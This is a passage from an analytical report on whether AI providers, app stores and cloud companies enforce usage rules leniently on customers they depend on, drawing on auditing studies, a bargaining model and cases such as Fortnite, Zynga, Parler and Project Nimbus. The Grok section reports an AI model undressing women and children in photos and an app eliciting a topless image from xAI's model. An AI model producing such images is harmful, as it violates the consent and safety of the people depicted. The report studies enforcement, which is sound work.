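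Reynolds and Francis found no sign that auditors favored important clients. Among 2,439 companies in possible financial trouble, an office's larger clients were somewhat more likely to receive a going-concern warning, a public statement that the company may not survive the coming year, though this result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.06). There was stronger evidence that larger clients made less use of accruals, the accounting estimates with which managers can shift profit from one year to another. They concluded that auditors feared lawsuits and damage to their reputations more than losing fees.

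This finding calls for some caution. Reynolds and Francis had to estimate fees from the clients' sales. Francis also held a professorship named after KPMG, one of the five firms. He sent the paper to the Securities and Exchange Commission to dispute one of the arguments for a proposed ban on consulting by auditors. *Reexamining the influence of large clients on office-level auditor reporting decisions* (Lim, 2016) repeated the analysis with newer data and actual fees, and found the opposite result for accruals, with auditors giving higher-paying clients more freedom. Auditors were no more or less likely to issue these clients going-concern warnings.

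The evidence from China fits the model more closely. *Client importance, institutional improvements, and audit quality in China* reports that from 1995 to 2000, individual auditors were less likely to issue critical opinions on clients that mattered more to them. From 2001 to 2004, after legal and regulatory changes that favored investors, they were more likely to do so. This suggests that H had risen enough to outweigh the fees, although other things in China also changed in those years.

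In *Client importance and audit quality*, Chen, Li and Chi also studied China but used audit adjustments, which the public never sees. By that measure, important clients received lower-quality audits. Lim's results point the same way, since outsiders can read a going-concern warning but find it hard to judge an accrual. Auditors seem more willing to favor a client where few people will notice.

Spreading revenue over many clients may help as well. *The effect of big four office size on audit quality* reported that larger offices did better audits and issued more going-concern warnings, even after allowing for client size. However, this may be because larger offices have more expertise.

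Auditors are probably stricter than AI providers would be in the same position, because investors can sue auditors and checking is the service they sell. Providers may be more like the outside firms described in *Compliance Gatekeepers* (2024), which companies hire to check whether they follow various rules. Those firms rarely face lawsuits, even after huge failures, and the executives who hire them don't necessarily want them to be strict.

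In theory, AI providers would be more lenient toward customers who bring in more revenue when a breach involves commercial rules or is hard for outsiders to see. Revenue would make little difference once harm to people is public.

### Switching costs and bargaining power

A customer's ability to resist a provider's order depends partly on whether it can leave. In *Fine-Tuning Games*, Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2023) modeled a company that builds a general model and a specialist that adapts it for one field. The two companies first agree how to share the revenue, then each invests in the product. Laufer and colleagues found that the two usually share revenue even when one has far higher costs, because either can walk away. A specialist's departure stops the whole project only if there are no other specialists to carry on.

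The bargaining model assumes that both sides know each other's costs and that each gets nothing without a deal. But a startup that has built its product around one provider's AI model takes a loss if it leaves, because it must pay to rebuild. The bargaining model also covers a product's performance, not its harms or rules, so applying it to a usage policy takes an extra step. If switching costs weaken a startup when it bargains over price, they should also weaken it in a dispute about safeguards.

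For the tutoring company, switching costs are part of D. If losing access would cost it $500,000 because it would miss a whole exam season, a 5% chance of a sanction means an expected loss of $25,000, which makes the $20,000 safeguard worth buying. If it already has a second provider connected, D may be close to zero, and no realistic level of monitoring will persuade it to buy the safeguard. HEC Paris' *Digital Platforms Now Write Rules*, which summarizes Madhulika Kaul's research on platforms such as Airbnb and Uber, reports that competing platforms weaken compliance by encouraging people to get around the rules.

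A provider can order a customer with high switching costs to add a filter without much fear that the customer will leave. It also expects to earn from that customer for longer, so m is higher and removing the customer is less attractive. Customers with high switching costs should therefore receive more orders to change their products, obey more of them, and lose access less often. They should also obey more commercial rules, including those that don't make anyone safer.

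A provider that can make its customers do the safety work may do less itself. In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) extended their model to include safety and a regulator, and found that weak rules imposed only on the specialist can make the final product less safe.

Suppose, for example, that each unit of safety brings in $2 million of revenue, which the model maker and the specialist split equally, and that adding x units costs either of them x² million dollars. Without regulation, each adds half a unit, the product reaches a safety level of 1, and the model maker earns $750,000. Now a regulator requires the specialist to deliver a product with a safety level of at least 0.9. If the model maker adds nothing, the specialist has to supply all 0.9, which costs $810,000 and leaves it a $90,000 profit. The model maker collects $900,000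 without spending anything, so it stops investing, and safety falls from 1 to 0.9.

The example keeps the revenue split fixed, whereas Laufer and colleagues let the two sides bargain over it. They also found that suitable rules for both sides can raise safety and leave both better off, because each can then rely on the other to do its part. A usage policy sets minimum standards for the customer alone, and the provider writes it, not a government.

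### Credits and expected revenue

In the 2023 model, a model maker that could dictate the revenue split would still leave the specialist a share if the specialist could improve the product at lower cost than the model maker. If the specialist's costs were half the model maker's, the model maker would keep only two-thirds of the revenue, because a larger share leads the specialist to invest more, which raises total revenue. Free credits can work in a similar way, with the provider giving up money now in the hope that the startup will build something that sells.

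Credits should therefore protect a startup only if the provider expects it to grow. In theory, if two startups have the same credits and commit the same breach, the more promising one will get a warning and the other will lose its access. This result is uncomfortable for safety rules because a fast-growing startup also reaches more people.

Some of what looks like leniency toward subsidized startups may be inattention. A provider that gives small credits to thousands of companies can't spend $5,000 investigating each one. A startup that is running out of cash has little left to lose, so D is small and even a strict provider's threats don't work well on it.

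### When the customer is a rival

Suppose the provider launches its own study assistant for teenagers and would gain $50,000 because some of the tutoring company's students would switch to it if the tutor disappeared. In the earlier example that counted future revenue, the provider kept the company because removing it would have saved $20,000 and cost $65,000. Removal is now worth $70,000 and still costs $65,000, so the provider removes the company, although the breach and the danger to students are the same.

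Without a breach, the $50,000 would not have been enough reason for the provider to remove the company. Because there was a breach, the provider could truthfully say it removed the company for breaking a safety rule, even though it would have kept a non-competitor that broke the same rule.

In theory, providers will remove rivals for safety breaches they would tolerate in other customers. The difference should be larger for commercial rules, where r is nearly the whole reason to act. Alarm among other customers discourages such removals, because any company whose product the provider might copy next has a reason to sign up with a second provider. A removal on safety grounds probably causes less alarm than one on commercial grounds, which gives a provider some reason to cite a safety rule when it has the choice. One such case proves little, so the best test is to compare how a provider treats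 a rival and a non-rival that have committed the same breach.

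## How did app stores treat the developers who depended on them?

OpenAI's known suspensions for safety breaches all involved small customers, so they can't show how a platform treats a developer it needs. App stores and social networks have a longer record of dealing with developers, including some very large ones. Facebook opened its site to outside developers in 2007, and Apple and Google opened their app stores a year later. All three companies wrote their own rules, enforced them against firms that had built businesses on their platforms, and took a share of those firms' sales.

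### Review, removal and commission

Developers send finished iPhone apps to Apple, whose staff check them against the company's guidelines before they go on sale. Updates go through the same review. Google, which relies more on software, says it runs more than 10,000 safety checks on every app it publishes, alongside human review, and keeps checking apps afterward. Either company can reject a submission, remove an app already on sale or close the developer's account. Both take a commission of up to 30% on digital purchases inside apps, but not on physical goods and services such as taxi rides.

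Apple reviewed 9.1 million submissions in 2025 and rejected 2.1 million, according to its *2025 App Store Transparency Report*. It also removed 166,899 apps, about twice the 82,509 that AppleInsider gives for 2024. Of the apps removed in 2025, Apple removed 90,608 for fraud, 72,271 in a cleanup of outdated apps, and only 360 for sexual or pornographic content.

Developers appealed 26,305 removals, and Apple restored 423 apps, or about one for every 62 appeals. Anthropic's users succeeded about twice as often when they appealed account bans. Apple attributes its low rate to the fact that most developers who appeal had lost their apps for fraud or illegality. Developers do better if they can fix a problem before the app goes on sale, since Apple approved 387,087 submissions after first rejecting them.

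In 2025, Google blocked 1.75 million apps that broke its policies and banned more than 80,000 developer accounts, down from 333,000 in 2023, according to Mobile Marketing Reads' *Google blocked 1.75 million policy-violating apps and banned 80,000 developers*. Google says its protections deter bad actors, but bans would also fall if it had become more lenient or worse at detecting violations. Google's totals don't separate large developers from small ones.

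### Uber, Facebook and Fortnite

Uber's iPhone app could identify a phone even after the owner deleted the app and erased the device, which broke Apple's privacy guidelines. Travis Kalanick, then Uber's chief executive, had told employees to hide this from Apple's engineers, according to a *New York Times* profile summarized by the privacy association IAPP. At a meeting in 2015, Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, threatened to pull the app, and Kalanick agreed to stop. When the threat became public two years later, Uber said it had used the technique to catch drivers who earned bonuses with fake accounts on stolen phones, and denied tracking individuals who had deleted the app (Lui, 2017, *Uber Denies Tracking Users Who Have Deleted the Ride-Hailing App*).

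Apple's guidelines allow it to expel developers who hide features in their apps. Uber deliberately hid one for months, yet Apple gave it a chance to fix the problem in private. Apple had more to fear from iPhone owners who would miss the app than from lost fees, since it earned no commission on Uber's rides.

Apple sanctioned Facebook publicly but narrowly in 2019. That January, *TechCrunch* reported that Facebook was paying people, some as young as 13, to install an app that monitored almost everything they did on their phones. Facebook said participants had agreed to the monitoring. It had distributed the app with an enterprise certificate, which lets a company put its own apps on employees' iPhones without Apple's review. Apple withdrew the certificate the next day and restored it about a day later. In the meantime, Facebook's internal apps stopped working on its employees' iPhones, but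 Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp stayed in the App Store. Apple said it would withdraw the certificate of any developer that used one to distribute apps to consumers, and it withdrew Google's that week, also for about a day.

The sanction put pressure on Facebook without inconveniencing iPhone owners, much as a model provider might withhold its newest model from a large customer.

Apple was much harsher with Epic Games, the maker of Fortnite. In August 2020 Epic let players pay it directly at a discount, which avoided the stores' 30% commission. Apple and Google removed the game within hours. An Apple executive later testified that Fortnite had earned Apple more than $100 million in commissions. Apple offered to take the game back if Epic dropped the payment option, but Epic sued instead. Fortnite did not return to the American App Store until May 2025, after a judge had found Apple in contempt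 of an earlier order about outside payments.

The commission Apple earned from Fortnite didn't protect the game, because Epic had broken the rules to avoid paying it. If Apple had allowed the breach, other developers would have had good reason to copy it. Apple also argues that its payment system protects customers from fraud, so the rule requiring it has some safety benefit, but nobody had accused Epic of cheating its players.

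### Facebook's partners and Zynga

Facebook enforced one of its most important privacy rules unevenly. Until 2015, an app could collect data about the people who installed it and about their friends, who had never agreed to this. Facebook then closed off the friends' data for most developers. In December 2018, a British parliamentary committee published internal emails showing that Facebook had kept fuller access open for selected companies, including Netflix, Airbnb and Lyft. In a 2013 email, an employee proposed requiring certain apps to spend $250,000 a year on advertising to keep their data access.

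Facebook replied that it had never sold data, that it had not adopted the advertising proposal, and that the extensions were short and kept apps from breaking. The emails came from a lawsuit by a developer that had lost its access, so the selection may be unflattering. Even so, Facebook relaxed, for companies it valued, a rule that protected people, and for several years hardly anyone outside Facebook could tell. Auditors in China were similarly easier on important clients where the public couldn't see.

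Facebook also depended heavily on one of its developers, Zynga, which made FarmVille and other games on the site. Zynga accounted for about 12% of Facebook's revenue in 2011, according to Facebook's *Registration Statement on Form S-1* (2012), filed before the company went public. The Los Angeles Times' *Facebook got 12% of its revenue from Zynga* (2012) put this at roughly $444 million. The 12% included processing fees on virtual goods and Zynga's own ad purchases, but not what other advertisers paid to appear beside its games. Facebook warned investors that its results could suffer if "we fail to maintain good relations with Zynga".

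Zynga had obtained special terms before it reached that size. In May 2010, when it brought in less than 10% of Facebook's revenue, the two companies signed an addendum to Facebook's standard payments agreement, as MarTech's *Facebook’s $5 Billion IPO, By The Numbers [CHARTS]* noted. Zynga agreed to use Facebook's payment system as the main one in its games on the site, and Facebook kept up to 30% of players' purchases. Zynga had reportedly been threatening to leave, but it had little prospect of doing well elsewhere because more than 90% of its revenue came through Facebook.

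Zynga's importance didn't exempt it from every rule. Messages from apps to users had helped games like FarmVille spread, but Facebook cut them back and acknowledged that such limits had sometimes hurt its relations with developers. Facebook also had a commercial reason for the limits, since advertising made up 85% of its revenue in 2011 and users tired of game notifications might have visited less.

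The closest thing to a matched comparison between large and small developers dates from October 2010, when *The Wall Street Journal* reported that the ten most popular apps on Facebook, including FarmVille, were passing users' identification numbers to outside companies. Facebook briefly took down the games of LOLapps, a much smaller developer, and left FarmVille running. Facebook may have favored the larger developer, or LOLapps may have committed a more serious breach. Facebook said that most developers had passed on the numbers unintentionally.

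### Nudify apps

In 2026 researchers found apps in both Google's and Apple's stores that plainly broke the stores' rules on sexual content. These "nudify" apps turn a photograph of a clothed person into a nude image, usually without that person's consent. In January the Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog group, tested apps with AI-generated pictures of fictional women. In *Broken Promises*, the group reported that 55 apps in Google Play and 47 in Apple's store could undress the women fully or partly, including 38 that were in both stores.

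The analytics firm AppMagic estimated that the apps had earned $117 million over their lifetimes. At a commission of 30%, the stores' share would be about $35 million. They would have earned less than that from nude deepfakes, because many purchases carry a lower commission and some users had harmless purposes. Apple and Google each take in hundreds of billions of dollars a year, so they would hardly tolerate nude deepfakes for this commission, and they probably hadn't looked closely enough at the apps.

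Once they had a list of the apps, Apple told CNBC that it had removed 28 and warned other developers to fix theirs, and Google removed 31. But in April the Tech Transparency Project searched both stores for words such as "nudify" and "undress", and about 40% of the top results could still render women nude or scantily clad, according to its report *Dangerous by Design*. The stores' autocomplete suggestions led to more such apps, and both stores ran ads for them. Thirty-one of the apps were rated suitable for minors. Apple then removed another 15 apps and Google removed seven. Apple declined to comment on the April findings. A Google spokesman said that when people report violations, "we investigate and take appropriate action", but this doesn't explain why Google hadn't found the apps by searching its own store.

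A larger audit tested whether the stores treat popular apps differently. *Dual-Use AI Face Swap Apps Are Mostly Unsafe* (Daffalla, Chao and Zeng, 2026) tested 155 apps by trying to put a clothed person's face on a nude body, using four pairs of AI-generated images that varied by sex and skin tone. All four swaps worked in 109 of the apps. This failure was more common on iPhones (80% of apps) than on Android (59%). One possible reason is that Google explicitly requires generative AI apps to block prohibited content, while Apple has no specific rule for them.

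Daffalla and colleagues found no statistically significant link between an app's popularity and its safety in either store. The iPhone result was fairly close to the usual threshold and the test included only 65 apps, so a modest link remains possible. They also found that 56% of the unsafe apps charged for face swaps, compared with 30% of the safe ones. A store that favored apps that bring in money would produce this pattern, but so would customers willing to pay for nude images.

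Reface, the most popular app in the audit, had more than 100 million Android installs. It blocked three of the image pairs but failed to block the one with the darker-skinned man. Reface's lawyer told the Tech Transparency Project that Google had investigated the app after the January report and found it fully compliant. Google may have examined the app's ready-made templates without testing it on all kinds of people.

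Some developers also hide the harmful use from reviewers. 404 Media's *Apple’s Huge “Dual Use” Face Swap App Problem Is Not Going Away* describes apps that look innocent in Apple's store while their makers advertise nude deepfakes on other sites. A reviewer who sees only the app and its store page could reasonably approve it.

### Grok

Grok belongs to Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, and is also built into his social network, X. In January 2026, people on X used it to digitally undress women and children in photographs, at an estimated peak of 6,700 images an hour. In a letter published by Senator Wyden's office, three American senators urged Apple and Google to remove the Grok and X apps. They contrasted the companies' inaction with their quick removal of apps for reporting where immigration officers were.

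X and Grok both stayed in the app stores. Critics suspected that Apple and Google treat rich companies with many users more leniently, a suspicion previously raised about Meta's apps, according to heise online's *Grok allegedly close to App Store expulsion*. Apple told the senators in a private letter, which NBC News later obtained, that it had found both apps in violation and demanded changes. Apple said X then "substantially resolved its violations" but Grok did not, so it rejected Grok's update and warned that it might remove the app, as Mediaite's *Apple Threatened to Drop Elon Musk’s Grok From App Store* reported. Apple approved a later version after finding that Grok had "substantially improved".

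Apple's threat against Grok's own app seems to have worked. The app refused to undress women when the Tech Transparency Project tested it for its April report. But Uncensored AI, an app from a developer in Tokyo that sent users' requests to xAI's model, produced a topless image when asked. The developer said he'd had "no idea" that Grok could make such content and tightened his moderation settings, but he kept using Grok. xAI did not respond to questions. Apple could order changes to individual apps, but only xAI could impose a safeguard on every customer that used its model.

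| Case | Kind of rule | First known response | App in the store during the dispute? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uber, 2015 | Safety (privacy) | Private threat | Yes |
| Facebook, 2019 | Safety and commercial | Certificate withdrawn for about a day | Yes |
| Fortnite, 2020 | Commercial | Removal within hours | No |
| Nudify apps, January 2026 | Safety | Removals and some warnings | Dozens removed |
| Grok, 2026 | Safety | Private demand for changes | Yes |

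Apple gave Uber and xAI time to correct safety breaches, but it removed Epic's app from the store the same day Epic broke a commercial rule. The contrast is a little unfair to Apple, because Epic broke the rule openly and refused to back down, and Uber might have lost its app too if Kalanick had refused. Private warnings may also be more common than they seem. Uber's became public through a newspaper profile and Grok's through a letter to senators, and reporters rarely pay such attention to small developers.

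### Studies of many apps

Outside these disputes, popularity did not fully protect apps with suspicious age ratings. In *Detecting Content Rating Violations in Android Applications*, Denipitiyage, Silva and colleagues (2025) trained a model to predict a game's age rating from its description and images. They checked whether 15,985 apps were still in Google Play nine months after first collecting the data. Of the apps whose official ratings looked too low, 45.7% had disappeared, compared with 29.1% of those whose ratings matched the model's prediction. The gap appeared at every level of downloads above 100.

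Developers also withdraw apps for their own reasons, so Google did not remove every app that disappeared. Many of the model's flags were also false alarms. Denipitiyage and colleagues examined 350 games with especially large mismatches by hand and judged only 62 to be likely violations. Of these, 14 had left the store and 20 had received a higher age rating. Correction was somewhat more common than leaving the store, as one would expect if platforms prefer correcting apps to removing them.

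Popular apps have also been removed from Apple's App Store. *Demystifying Removed Apps in iOS App Store* (2021) counted more than a million removals in 18 months, and about 5% of the removed apps were popular. To judge whether Apple was lenient with popular apps, we would need to know what share of them broke the rules and stayed.

Other studies found that Google weakly enforced some rules even where checking should be easy. *The Cost of Convenience* (2026) compared the permissions that loan apps request with Google's policy, which bars lenders from requesting some of them. A permission gives an app access to something on the phone, such as the contact list. Apps have to declare permissions in their files, so software can check for them. Among approved apps, 69 of 191 in Nigeria broke Google's policy, as did 28 of 56 in the Philippines and 9 of 11 in Pakistan.

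Some large developers also broke the rules. *Not Seen, Not Heard in the Digital World!* (Sun, Xue and colleagues, 2023) identified four developers with between 43 and 150 children's apps each. Every one of those apps contained at least five trackers (software that collects data about users) that Google's policy disallowed. This shows that a large developer can break the rules for a long time, but not that Google would have been stricter with a small one.

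None of these studies clearly shows that app stores were more lenient with popular apps, but the individual disputes suggest that they were with a few companies whose apps were the most popular. Both can be true, because an app with a million downloads is still easy to replace, whereas many people would have thought less of an iPhone that couldn't run Uber.

### What carries over to AI models

App stores and AI providers both write their own rules, earn money from harmful use until they stop it, and learn of many breaches from outsiders. OpenAI learned of FoloToy's breach this way.

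When Apple reviews an app, it can look at the screens, the age rating and the store description, but it can't see what customers will type after buying the app. A model provider often can, so xAI was in a better position than Apple to notice a request to show a woman topless. Apple's review is also weaker for AI apps than for ordinary ones, because a developer can switch to another model after approval without changing anything the reviewer saw.

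When Apple removes an app, people who have already installed it can usually keep using it, but a product that runs on a single model stops working once the provider cuts off its API access. An AI provider can therefore stop harm faster, but its mistakes also do more damage.

Customers of AI providers have more alternatives than app developers had. For most of the App Store's history, developers had no other practical way to sell apps to iPhone owners, yet Apple still negotiated with Uber and xAI. A startup can move to a competing model, with some difficulty, so an AI provider has less reason than Apple had to expect a large customer to give in.

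An AI provider may also depend more on individual customers than Apple does. Even the commissions from Fortnite were a tiny part of Apple's revenue, so Apple could afford to lose them for years. For a provider that gets a tenth of its revenue from one customer, Facebook's relationship with Zynga is a better precedent.

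## How did cloud companies enforce their rules on customers?

Apple's reviewers can at least open an app and look at it. A cloud company rents out computers and storage on which customers run their own software. It sees each customer's account name, bill, and use of storage, computing and traffic. It usually promises not to look at the customer's data, so it may know little more about the product than any visitor to the customer's website. A model provider that reads prompts knows more, unless it sells the model through a cloud.

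Losing a cloud host is nonetheless worse for most companies than losing a place in an app store. If the homework tutor's cloud company suspended it, the website, the app and the students' saved work would all go offline. A second AI model would not help, because the tutor would have no servers to run the software that calls it.

### WikiLeaks and Parler

In late 2010 WikiLeaks began publishing a collection of about 250,000 American diplomatic cables. After attackers overwhelmed its host, WikiLeaks moved its site to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, which removed the site within days. Amazon did so after a call from the office of Senator Joe Lieberman, according to *Amazon Issues Statement on WikiLeaks* (2010). Lieberman also criticized the company publicly, but Amazon denied that political pressure had influenced it (Schwartz, 2010, *Amazon Responds to WikiLeaks Reports*).

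In an explanation reprinted in Boing Boing's *Amazon* (2010), Amazon said WikiLeaks had broken the terms of service by publishing documents it had no rights to. Amazon also said WikiLeaks could not have checked so many documents for names of people who might come to harm. James Ball, a WikiLeaks volunteer, replied that the site had published only about 300 cables by then and that news organizations had redacted all of them. Amazon's safety argument was therefore mostly about what WikiLeaks might publish later. Its objection about ownership would arguably have applied to any newspaper that put leaked documents on an AWS server.

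Amazon did not mention any warning to WikiLeaks in its statement. WikiLeaks had been a customer for only a few days and can't have mattered to AWS's revenue. It soon found another host.

Parler, a social network popular with supporters of Donald Trump, had been an AWS customer since 2018 and claimed 15 million accounts. After Trump's supporters attacked the US Capitol on January 6, 2021, Amazon told Parler on January 9 that it would suspend all services at 11:59 p.m. the next day. Parler went offline as scheduled and sued Amazon the following morning.

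*Order Denying Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (US District Court for the Western District of Washington, 2021) records both sides' accounts. Amazon said it had repeatedly raised violent posts with Parler in the preceding weeks. Parler said Amazon had seemed willing to cooperate and even to expand their business together. Parler admitted to a backlog of about 26,000 posts that "potentially encouraged violence", which it blamed on a surge of new users. It did not deny that some posts broke Amazon's policy.

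Parler mainly argued that the contract gave it 30 days to fix a breach. One clause let either side terminate if the other left a material breach uncorrected for 30 days. But the next clause let Amazon terminate immediately whenever it had the right to suspend, and it had that right whenever it determined that Parler was in breach. Judge Barbara Rothstein read the clauses together and concluded that Parler was unlikely to win. In effect, Parler would get 30 days only if Amazon chose to allow them. Anthropic's terms leave the tutoring company in a similar position.

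Parler also argued that Amazon was favoring Twitter, where users had posted similar material. Rothstein answered that AWS did not host Twitter's main service, so it had nothing to suspend. But less than a month before cutting off Parler, Amazon had signed a contract to start hosting that service. Because hosting had not yet begun, the case can't show whether AWS would have treated a larger social network more gently.

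Rothstein accepted that being driven out of business could count as irreparable harm, but Parler had weakened this claim by admitting that money could compensate for much of its loss. She also held that the public interest didn't favor forcing Amazon to host violent posts. Her ruling covered only the request for immediate relief and came before either side had to hand over internal documents.

By then, Rosenblatt (2021) reported in *Parler loses early legal battle*, Parler had only a bare-bones web page that relied on a Russian-owned service. It returned with a new host in February. Apple and Google had removed Parler's app that same weekend in January, but people who had already installed it could keep posting until Amazon switched off the servers.

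The amount Parler paid AWS is not public. AWS took in about $45 billion in 2020, so even $10 million a year from Parler would have been about 0.02% of its revenue.

### Cloudflare

Cloudflare protects websites against attacks like the one that drove WikiLeaks to Amazon, and speeds up their delivery. Another company usually hosts those sites, so Cloudflare long argued that it should not judge what its customers published. It made well-known exceptions for three sites.

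In August 2017 Cloudflare dropped the Daily Stormer, a neo-Nazi site, days after a white-supremacist rally in Charlottesville at which a driver killed a counter-protester. Matthew Prince, its chief executive, told employees that he had woken up in a bad mood and decided to do it. He said the tipping point was the claim by the site's operators that Cloudflare secretly shared their views. This reason is closer to protecting the company's reputation than to applying a safety rule.

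Two years later Cloudflare dropped 8chan, a message board, with a few hours' notice. A gunman in El Paso had apparently posted his manifesto there before killing shoppers at a Walmart, and 8chan had been linked to two other attacks earlier that year. In September 2022 Cloudflare blocked Kiwi Farms, a forum whose users harassed people online and offline, only days after publicly defending its reluctance to cut off customers. One of the forum's targets was leading a campaign against Cloudflare, but the company said it acted because threats on the forum had become an emergency.

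None of these sites could have brought Cloudflare much revenue, and all three later found other ways to get back online. But Cloudflare said that after the first two removals, authoritarian governments sent it more demands to drop human rights groups. A provider that shows it will remove one customer under pressure may have to spend more time refusing to remove others.

### Microsoft and an Israeli military unit

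On August 6, 2025, *The Guardian* reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military signals intelligence agency, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure, Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft, whose standard terms forbid mass surveillance of civilians, announced a review on August 15.

Microsoft's vice chair explained the result of the company's review to employees on September 25 (Smith, *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*). Investigators looked only at Microsoft's own records, such as financial statements, emails and internal documents, and did not open any of the Israeli defense ministry's files. They found evidence that supported parts of the newspaper's report, including the ministry's use of storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. Microsoft then disabled certain subscriptions.

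Smith thanked *The Guardian* and acknowledged that some of its sources had information Microsoft could not access because of its privacy commitments. This is the clearest admission by a cloud company that it depends on outsiders to find breaches. Microsoft had said a few months earlier that it found no evidence of harmful use, according to the Quaker group AFSC's *Microsoft revokes Israeli military access to technology used to surveil Palestinians*, but it probably could not have found much without looking at the customer's data.

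The unit had seven weeks between the article and the cutoff, which was plenty of time to move the recordings. It appears to have moved them out of the Netherlands within days of the article and planned to transfer them to AWS, according to a *Guardian* extract in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Microsoft terminates IDF's access to technology used to operate mass surveillance system*. Amazon did not respond to the newspaper. Microsoft's decision may have made surveillance less convenient, but there is little sign that the decision ended it.

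Microsoft also kept most of the relationship. Amnesty International noted that the company continued to supply other products to the defense ministry, and Smith said its cybersecurity work for Israel would go on. The unit's payments aren't public, but Azure took in more than $75 billion in Microsoft's 2025 financial year. Pressure from employees may have mattered more to Microsoft than the lost fees. Democracy Now!'s *Google and Amazon Violated Their Own Terms of Service* (2025) credited a campaign by current and former workers with forcing the decision, and Smith addressed his explanation to staff.

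### Project Nimbus

In 2021, Google and Amazon won a $1.2 billion contract called Project Nimbus to supply cloud computing and AI tools to the Israeli government, including the military. The reported terms would make it very hard for either company to do what Microsoft did.

Before Google bid on Project Nimbus, a cloud contract with Israel, a company lawyer warned executives that Google would have to accept "a non negotiable contract on terms favourable to the government". The Intercept's *Documents Contradict Google’s Claims About Its Project Nimbus Contract With Israel* (2024) quotes his email and an Israeli overview of the contract. According to the overview, "Adjusted Terms of Service" replace the cloud providers' standard terms, and the government may use any service in their catalogs in any way. The adjusted terms are secret.

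Google's managers knew that Project Nimbus, the company's cloud contract with Israel, would weaken enforcement. According to The Intercept's *Google Worried It Couldn’t Control How Israel Uses Project Nimbus, Files Reveal* (2025), an internal report from early 2021 predicted "very limited visibility" into what the customer did. The report also said customers could use the services for anything allowed by the laws that applied to them. A consultancy Google had hired advised it to withhold AI tools from the military. When reporters asked whether the companies could end the service, a lawyer at Israel's finance ministry said the tender did not allow it.

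Israel's contract with Google and Amazon bars the companies from restricting its use of their services, even when that use breaks their terms, and sets penalties if they do, according to +972 Magazine's account in The Wire's *No restrictions and a secret wink*. +972 investigated the contract with Local Call and *The Guardian*, using leaked finance ministry documents that included what they called a finalized version of it.

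Google says its terms of service and acceptable use policy govern Nimbus. It told Engadget (*Google and Amazon's Israeli cloud contracts*, 2025) that a request for bids "does not reflect a final contract". This is a fair objection to relying on the tender documents, but it doesn't apply to the report of a finalized contract. Google also declined to explain the adjusted terms when The Intercept asked. Both of Google's claims could be literally true if by "terms of service" it means the adjusted ones.

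Nimbus was a large contract, but Google didn't depend on it. Google estimated that a data center built for Israel could bring in $3.3 billion from 2023 to 2027, partly from banks and other private customers. That is about $660 million a year, or 2% of Google Cloud's revenue in 2023. Israel seems to have won its terms because it negotiated before signing, while rival cloud companies were competing for the work. A startup that accepts standard terms with a click never gets this chance, and a company that later becomes a major customer may already have missed it.

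### Public pressure and contract terms

| Case | Trigger | Notice | Customer's share of revenue | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiLeaks, 2010 | Leaked cables; senator's criticism | None mentioned | Negligible | Removed; found another host |
| Three sites at Cloudflare, 2017–2022 | Deadly violence or a public campaign | Hours at most | Negligible | Removed; later back online |
| Parler, 2021 | Capitol riot | About a day | Very small | Offline for about a month |
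| Israeli military unit, 2025 | Newspaper investigation | Review announced six weeks ahead | Not public, probably very small | Some services withdrawn; data reportedly already moved |
| Project Nimbus, 2021 onward | Protests and press reports | Not applicable | About 2% of Google Cloud by Google's estimate | No known suspension |

The removed customers had mostly been behaving the same way for some time before they lost service. Kiwi Farms had been used for harassment for years, and Parler's moderators were already behind before the riot. The companies' standard terms already allowed them to act, but they did so when the customer became notorious, apparently because of the publicity.

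Comparing Microsoft's case with Nimbus, the Google and Amazon contract, supports this. Both involve the Israeli defense ministry during the same war, and employees protested at all three companies. Microsoft had standard terms to enforce and withdrew some services. The digital-rights group EFF wrote to Google and Amazon about Nimbus, and more than a year and a half later it said neither had taken meaningful action.

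The evidence differed as well as the contracts. *The Guardian* told Microsoft which unit was using its services, what for, and where the data was stored, while critics of Nimbus have had less detailed evidence of what runs on it. Google and Amazon may also not have wanted to suspend anything, and a contract that forbids suspension can give a company an excuse to keep a customer.

As with OpenAI's known suspensions, the cases that became public were mostly controversial ones, which helps explain why publicity came before each removal. Clouds routinely cut off spammers and accounts that spread malicious software, with little publicity. If Amazon's account of its earlier complaints to Parler is right, it tried private enforcement first, and other customers may have fixed their products after similar messages. Political speech and war are also unusual grounds for suspension, so these cases are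 weak evidence of how a cloud would treat a tutoring company that skipped a safety filter.

### When a cloud's partner needs the same chips

A cloud company can also harm a startup by giving it less computing power, without accusing it of anything. *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), a staff report by the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), examined Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's separate partnerships with Anthropic. The staff obtained internal documents from all five companies.

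In 2023 one cloud company wrote that it was "unable to serve a growing number of startups" that needed AI chips in short bursts but couldn't commit to long contracts. A cloud company also complained internally that a few large customers with steep discounts were using a disproportionate share of scarce chips. Some AI developers waited months for access that year.

The report's staff found signs that the AI partners' needs had at times left too little computing power for others, and they did not know whether the shortage had eased. The report does not identify any startup that a cloud company deliberately ranked behind its AI partner, but staff warned that a cloud company might have reason to limit supplies to its partner's rivals. Two of the five commissioners, Andrew Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak, dissented in part from the report (Ferguson, 2025, *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner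 Andrew N. Ferguson*).

Chip scarcity affects enforcement even if no cloud favors particular customers. A startup that expects to wait months for chips elsewhere has more reason to follow its current cloud's rules. But if its service is slow because a larger customer has reserved the chips, the startup has not broken a rule and has no decision to appeal. Ramzanali and Rajan (2026) raise the similar concern in *AI Neutrality* that model providers could slow a competitor's service in ways that are harder to detect than a cutoff.

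The FTC report also shows that the companies that write usage policies for startups depend on cloud providers themselves. OpenAI agreed in 2019 to move its services to Azure, and changes to its public code suggest that it was still moving them 17 months later. European rules now remove some of the obstacles to leaving a cloud provider, but they don't make software written for one company's chips run on another's.

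Amazon had invested $8 billion in Anthropic by the end of 2024, and Anthropic had committed to spend at least $4 billion on AWS. If Amazon suspended Anthropic for breaking AWS's rules, it would lose a very large customer and damage its own investment. Amazon had no such investment in WikiLeaks or Parler.

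## What do free credits and discounted plans do to enforcement?

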